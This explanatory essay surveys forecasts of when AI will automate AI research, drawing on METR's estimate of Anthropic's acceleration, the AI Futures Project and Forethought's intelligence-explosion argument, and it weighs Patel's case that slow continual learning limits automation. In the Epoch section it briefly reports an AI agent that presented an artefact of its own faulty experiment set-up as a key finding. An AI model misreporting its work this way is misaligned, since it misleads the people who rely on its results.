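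Kokotajlo doubts that automating AI research requires either ability. Developers could train much larger versions of current systems on far more varied tasks, including much longer ones. A company can also pool the experience of all its deployed agents. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, 1,000 copies can do that practice in the same number of days as the person. To make up for weak continual learning, agents could manage large collections of files, and developers could update the weights regularly and quickly build new training tasks. He expected AI to bring the missing breakthroughs soon after it had greatly accelerated research.

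Some of these substitutes already work, as GPT-6 Astra's notes did in ARC-AGI-3, but regular weight updates remain unproven over months of use. Pooling experience across copies works best for skills that many agents can practise at once, but adding copies can't shorten a single experiment that takes three months.

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, adjusted his forecast for what the model leaves out. His median moved from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He thought that including data in the model would probably lengthen the timeline a bit, at least if developers could not fully rely on synthetic data. He didn't say how much of the extra year and a half was due to data.

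### Shorter forecasts in the spring and summer

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The post gives Lifland's previous median as slightly earlier than the December post did.) METR had revised its measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5.

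Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The forecasters moved their dates because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. None of their main reasons was a discovery about data efficiency or continual learning.

In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. It had added a second way to predict the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, close to the date from the time-horizon method. Lifland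 was still adding time for data bottlenecks.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for three models more capable than any Anthropic had released, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

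The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's capability index. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

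METR has substantial doubts about the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. One person's speedup also doesn't carry over to the whole company, where work may have to wait for experiments or computing power.

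For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The withheld material bears on learning speed. METR saw figures on improvements in data efficiency and found no sign that a shortage of data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

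The index measures what finished models can do, so a faster rise doesn't mean that they need less practice to learn. Anthropic could have improved its models by writing better training tasks more quickly, even if each model needed as much practice as before. METR also learned that research was speeding up mainly because AI was assisting people, and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

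### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. The forecasters' estimates ranged from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

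They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same number:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

This is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which more productive researchers don't automatically get. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speedup this large by November at less than 4%.

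Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods of extrapolation:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

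The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May. Several of the methods rely on data from the same company over roughly the same year, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. None of the methods requires an estimate of how much data a model needs to learn something new.

Mowshowitz, on thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought such errors very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

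### How long a task agents can finish at work

Naam argues that these forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google released similar figures with Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's calculation, agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure is already higher than the one OpenAI reported, because Naam allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

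Estimates from benchmark scores are about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times as long.

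A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if each takes four months, agents at OpenAI would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months. Naam replies that the length of real tasks is growing much more slowly. From June to October, OpenAI's figure rose far less than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. But five months at one company is a short record, and researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

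Naam attributes the gap mostly to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a computer has to be able to score them. Some of that messiness is probably a learning problem. An employee knows which old experiment failed and why a colleague distrusts a certain dataset, while an agent that starts with an empty context has to find this out. OpenAI's figures don't separate failures caused by missing this kind of knowledge from ordinary mistakes, so we can't tell from them how much it would help if agents learned faster.

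These figures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an assistant that reliably handles 16-minute tasks can greatly speed up a research team while people choose the projects and combine the pieces. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They left open how much came from AI.

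Replacing the researchers is a much bigger step than speeding them up, and Naam's evidence counts against this happening as early as 2027. It is strongest against forecasts based on METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project still considered the best single piece of evidence in the spring. The simpler methods in the November update rely more on research taste and on how much AI already speeds up research, so short task lengths are less direct evidence against them.

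### Which forecasts need fast learning

Of the forecasts here, Cotra's lifetime anchor most explicitly assumes efficient general learning, and she gave it only 5% of the weight. Some older forecasts made a similar assumption without stating it. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their dates for human-level AI on when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. They did not account for the extra training that a less efficient learner would need. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s.

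Kokotajlo expects automated research to lead to human-like learning if it hasn't arrived before research is automated. In the AI Futures Model, how soon that would happen depends on the last stage. With the December settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case, while in 38% of simulations each doubling took less time than the one before. Growing computing power would speed up progress in both cases, but new learning methods could still arrive years after the Automated Coder.

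In her neural-network anchors, Cotra takes the inefficiency of current training as given and estimates when developers will be able to pay for it. Extrapolations of time horizons, coding speedups and revenue don't include learning efficiency. In December 2025, for example, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, comparable to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculated date is the same whether AI learns each new job from ten examples or ten million, although the cost of providing those examples could determine whether the growth continues.

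## Does automating work and research require human-like learning?

A new employee learns much of a job from a few mistakes and corrections. An AI system that needs thousands of examples to learn the same things could still do the job if its developers can supply them, but people disagree about how much work could be automated this way. They also disagree about whether automating AI research requires human-like learning, because a system that learns slowly might still invent one that learns quickly.

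### Patel's argument about work

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who wrote *The data black hole at the center of AI*, has argued since 2025 that slow learning keeps much work out of AI's reach. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model acquires a skill only if developers train it on a large amount of data made for that skill.
2. After its release, a model doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as a person does.
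3. Much work is too varied, or too specific to one workplace, for developers to cover in advance.
4. Such work will therefore stay out of reach until models learn more as people do.

To support the first premise, Patel points to data companies' adverts for Word specialists to polish old documents and for lawyers to write realistic company filings. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that teaching models separate skills would be pointless if a human-like learner were close, since it could learn to use Excel or a web browser by itself. That inference is weak, because a company can profit from a model's Excel skills this year even if it expects a better learner in two years.

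Patel defended the second premise in a June 2025 essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a student who leaves after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Patel says that nobody would learn to play this way, yet written instructions are all that a user can give a model.

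Mowshowitz answers that a model can take in far more notes than a student, and that a user can return it to the same state and try again as often as necessary. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a model could learn on the job much as people do, by updating its weights after judging its own attempt or getting feedback from a colleague. Models are worse than people at judging their own work, and they learn less from each update, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

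### Checking work and practising it in bulk

Patel refined the third premise in June 2026. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asks why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding, although a computer can check the results of both. He argues that for models to improve quickly at a task, it has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can practise it at once, from the same starting point, in a simulation that always responds in the same way.

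Coding meets both conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and test what each one writes. Amazon, however, would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and office software, but so far this has taken a lot of human labour.

A court case is harder still. The verdict is easy to check, but it may take a year to arrive, and nobody can replay the trial with a different opening speech to find out which part of the argument worked. Patel says the same of building a company or winning an election. In such fields, he argues, a learner has to learn a lot from very few attempts.

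He expects the trouble with ordinary software to be temporary, because models good enough at coding could build the imitations themselves. Scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, have already improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes a task, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task. But nobody can build an imitation of a jury or an electorate that is accurate enough to trust.

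### The reply from scale

Patel also gives the main reply to his argument, which is that training may be extremely inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $10 million in expert data and computation. If people use the skill a billion times, it costs one cent per use. If the skill is one company's own procedure and staff use it 10,000 times, it costs $1,000 per use. The reply is therefore strong for common tasks, which make up much of what accountants and programmers do, but weak for knowledge that matters in only one workplace.

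Defenders of scale rely on learning within a session to supply that knowledge. Charlie O'Neill's reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, adds that the gap measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining is an outer loop, and how much data it needs matters less if the resulting model learns quickly in the inner loop. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts in ARC-AGI-3 support this. So does an experiment Ethan Mollick describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, and he could find no public instructions for doing so. The model studied the keyboard's software to learn how the lights and the knob worked, then wrote six working games on its first try.

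That took one session, whereas people often say that new employees need six months or more to become useful. Some defenders of scale hope to fit those six months into a model's context. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, 125 eight-hour days come to 2 million words, or somewhat more in tokens. According to Transformer, several companies offered contexts of 1 to 2 million tokens in early 2026, so the words alone would nearly fit. Images of the screen and the model's own reasoning would need much more room.

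A model also has to make good use of such a long record. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models may get worse at long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel thinks this hints that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had a similar limit, which rose when it trained with more attempts per task and a longer memory. Longer training tasks may therefore solve much of the problem, but each one costs more and takes longer to produce a result.

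Patel's last objection is that learning in context is wasteful. He estimates that 30–50% of a developer's computation goes to running models for users. That work reveals which mistakes a model makes in real companies, but none of it improves the weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that this matters. In Transformer's article, he calls continual learning a distraction and expects larger systems to gain something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

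Results on paid work have increasingly favored Lambert's view. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and counts how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. AI systems could not do most of this work a year earlier, and they improved without any published solution to continual learning. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends on delivery, so it requires less knowledge of a particular workplace than a permanent job does.

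### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October, Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its regular work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result, and somebody would have had to find and fix the mistakes, so the 65% is not the share of the work that the models saved.

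Only some of the failures were failures to learn. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but didn't pick up the style, and it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake. It ran an experiment that gave the models being tested too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported this as a key finding about those models. A competent researcher would check the set-up first, even without having worked at Epoch.

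*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Yet Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

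### A gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

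METR found a similar gap when it updated its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, while the length of coding tasks they could finish kept growing exponentially.

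These results show a large gap, but they are weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require repeated measurements on the same open-ended tasks, and the results of Epoch's two rounds were mixed. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month, while OpenAI's stayed the same.

Ease of checking doesn't explain everything either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working without help on the company's internal research tasks succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users, although a computer can test much of that code. They succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, which are harder to grade automatically, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the difference might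 come from how much each task depends on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems. An engineer who has worked on the serving code for two years knows things about it that no public text contains, and Patel says models fail to pick up this kind of knowledge.

### Why Patel treats AI research as an exception

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Until recently, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

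In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities, are worse than people at almost everything, and can't edit his videos. But he now thinks AI research has the same features that let models advance so quickly in mathematics. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and he notes that it did so without being able to ask deep new questions. In mathematics those questions matter most, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and it can often measure that directly, for example with pretraining loss.

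Better training methods improve models at many tasks, so a model good only at AI research would still have broad effects. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat, and making the data that go with it. Patel replied that data have improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. His study with Han supports this for pretraining, but it covers only public text collections, not the expert-written tasks that Patel considered indispensable in June.

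His own distinction between checking and practising also raises a difficulty. Small training experiments are easy to check and to practise, because an agent can run hundreds of them and compare the losses. Training a leading model is just as easy to check, but it takes months and uses much of a company's computing power, so nobody can practise it in bulk. Automated research could therefore improve quickly at whatever can be learned from small experiments, and much more slowly at predicting which results will hold at full size.

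### Forethought's route to an efficient learner

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in a 2026 article that a shortage of data probably won't stop a software intelligence explosion. This is a hypothesised period in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more computing hardware. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can match human researchers at AI research while it still learns inefficiently, because it has more copies, works faster and knows more.
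2. Research then speeds up a great deal.
3. Among other things, this research finds a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a person does.
4. The algorithm also works on jobs that played no part in its development.
5. AI companies collect enough data on those jobs within months and automate most of them.

The article defines a match in the first step by output. An AI company reaches it when its AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. At that point, the two together should do much better than either, perhaps as if the company had ten times as much research labour. Forethought assumes that labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing power for the rest, which gives

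$$10^{0.5} \approx 3$$

Software would then improve about three times as fast, and AI overall about twice as fast. The article calls these figures very rough.

The first step doesn't require AI to be good at everything a researcher does. People would keep doing the parts of the work for which little data exists, and AI working alone could compensate for its weakness in them, though less efficiently, by constantly checking its work and thinking for longer. The human brain shows that the third step is possible in principle. Forethought lists several routes to it, including better training algorithms, better in-context learning and synthetic data, and expects some combination of them to succeed. It is less sure that the first step will come soon, because companies might have to build training data for most parts of AI research, and little data exists on good research judgement.

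### The paradigm tax

Early in such an explosion, AI would face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents something equally important, no such literature will exist, and AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer. A company can compensate by having AI write the missing literature or by improving how models learn, but both take time and computation.

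When models' weights were updated on new text, they learned little from a single passage and much more from many rewritten versions of it. This suggests that retraining a model to use a new technique would take more than one description of the technique. Putting the description in the prompt would avoid retraining, but the models of early 2026 did poorly at learning from unfamiliar material in CL-bench. Newer models are probably much better at this.

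Forethought argues that the tax would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that one stage of improvement would take four months and the next stage one month. If the tax makes everything take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, and the second is still four times as fast as the first. More generally, if stage $n$ takes time $t_n$ and the tax multiplies it by $c_n$, the ratio between one stage and the next is

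$$\frac{c_{n+1}\,t_{n+1}}{c_n\,t_n}$$

A tax that lengthens every stage by the same factor doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To stop the acceleration in the example, the tax would have to grow more than fourfold from one stage to the next. But if each stage would otherwise take 90% as long as the one before, growth of about 11% would be enough. Forethought expects the tax to stay about the same, and to disappear once models can master a new technique from a short description. It could also grow, if each invention is further from anything people have written about, but nobody has measured how it changes.

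The article describes a second slowdown, which begins when training data is as good as the best human work. After that, people have no better examples for AI to copy, so it has to create its own. Forethought would be surprised if both slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Research judgement on a moving frontier

A reader commenting on Forethought's article questions the first two steps. Good research depends on judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and researchers have to keep updating that judgement from a small number of recent results as the field moves. If so, progress may not be able to accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, which would mean that an efficient learner has to come before the explosion.

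Forethought's partial answer is that no person has ten years' experience of a technique invented last month either, and that thousands of AI copies could read everything about it and practise with it at once. This works as long as practice takes little computation. Suppose a company can run 1,000 small experiments a week but only four full-sized training runs a year. More copies can design and study the small experiments, but they still get only four results a year that show what works at full size. Forethought recognises the related problem that some improvements only show their value with more computation, and says this could plausibly prevent an explosion. It counts this as a shortage of computing power instead of data, but a researcher trying to learn from the results is short of both.

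Research judgement was still mostly human in the autumn of 2026. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI staff who worked on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at recognising good ideas, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

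These accounts are consistent with the objection but don't confirm it. Models could have poor judgement because they learn slowly from recent results, or because developers have had little data to train judgement on. In the second case, a few years of recorded research decisions might be enough to train it. A useful test would be to give models and people the same few results from a new line of research, ask them to predict the next ones, and repeat this as more results arrive.

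### Whether a fast learner would work everywhere

The fourth step in Forethought's argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games by training from scratch on each. The transformer was first developed for language and is now also used for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people also use it to learn string theory.

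DeepMind's discovered learning rule, Disco57, also transferred widely, but it and AlphaZero needed a great deal of practice, so they are evidence only about slow learning algorithms. A fast learner needs a stronger prior, which could make it worse at unfamiliar tasks. Of Forethought's examples, only the human brain is both fast and general. Its success at writing, accounting and most other modern work is weaker evidence of generality, because people invented that work to suit human brains. People's ability to learn string theory is better evidence, since nobody designed the universe to be easy for people to learn.

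The distinction between algorithm and network also becomes less useful if the efficient learner uses in-context learning. Its learning algorithm would then be stored in the weights of a trained network, and Forethought agrees that trained networks transfer poorly. RL², for example, learned to search for good slot machines only among the odd-numbered ones. To guard against this, Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, such as an online game or an old government computer system, and continuing the search until a method transfers. That seems sensible, and it provides feedback that evolution lacked. Some uncertainty would remain about work that depends on physical contact or other people's reactions.

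Even an AI that learns very well needs experience to learn from. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. Companies might refuse to share what gives them an advantage over competitors, but an AI company could pay them or train a separate model for each. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. However, those 300 years would consist of 1,000 separate four-month recordings, so none would cover a whole tax year or show whether a decision turned out well two years later.

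### Predictions about continual learning

Several people put their expectations on record in 2025 and early 2026. Patel's and Kokotajlo's come from Mowshowitz's post, and the other three from Transformer:

| | Prediction or view |
|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns on the job as well as a person |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
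| Dario Amodei, August 2025 | Some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems" |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | Agreed with Patel that it is a major bottleneck |
| Sholto Douglas, by January 2026 | "Solved in a satisfying way" during 2026 |

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

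Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the only prediction that is nearly due. By early December 2026 it had not come true in the strict sense, which requires models to update their weights as they work. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, from October, says that the weights of released models still stay fixed, and guesses that safety concerns are holding companies back. According to Sequoia Capital, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed were still presenting continual learning that month as the problem their new company would solve. Kesslen's *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says* reports that Jain, the chief executive of the software company Glean, made the remark in its title in November. Jain sells a product meant to fix this, so he has an interest in saying so.

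"Satisfying" could also mean meeting a lower standard. Models now learn a great deal within a session and can carry notes from one session to the next, and someone who needs only that might call the problem solved. Or Anthropic could have better methods that it hasn't published.

Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken had also forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would use computers reliably enough that a person could tell it to do their taxes and it would collect the receipts, ask about doubtful cases and file the form. The highest score reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is 53.9%. That is some way from reliable, although filing taxes may be easier than the average task in the test.

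Douglas's forecast about robots was more accurate. He expected them to start working "much, much faster than people expect" in 2026. In August, two companies showed robots learning short tasks from a single demonstration. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It beat most systems built specifically to control robots.
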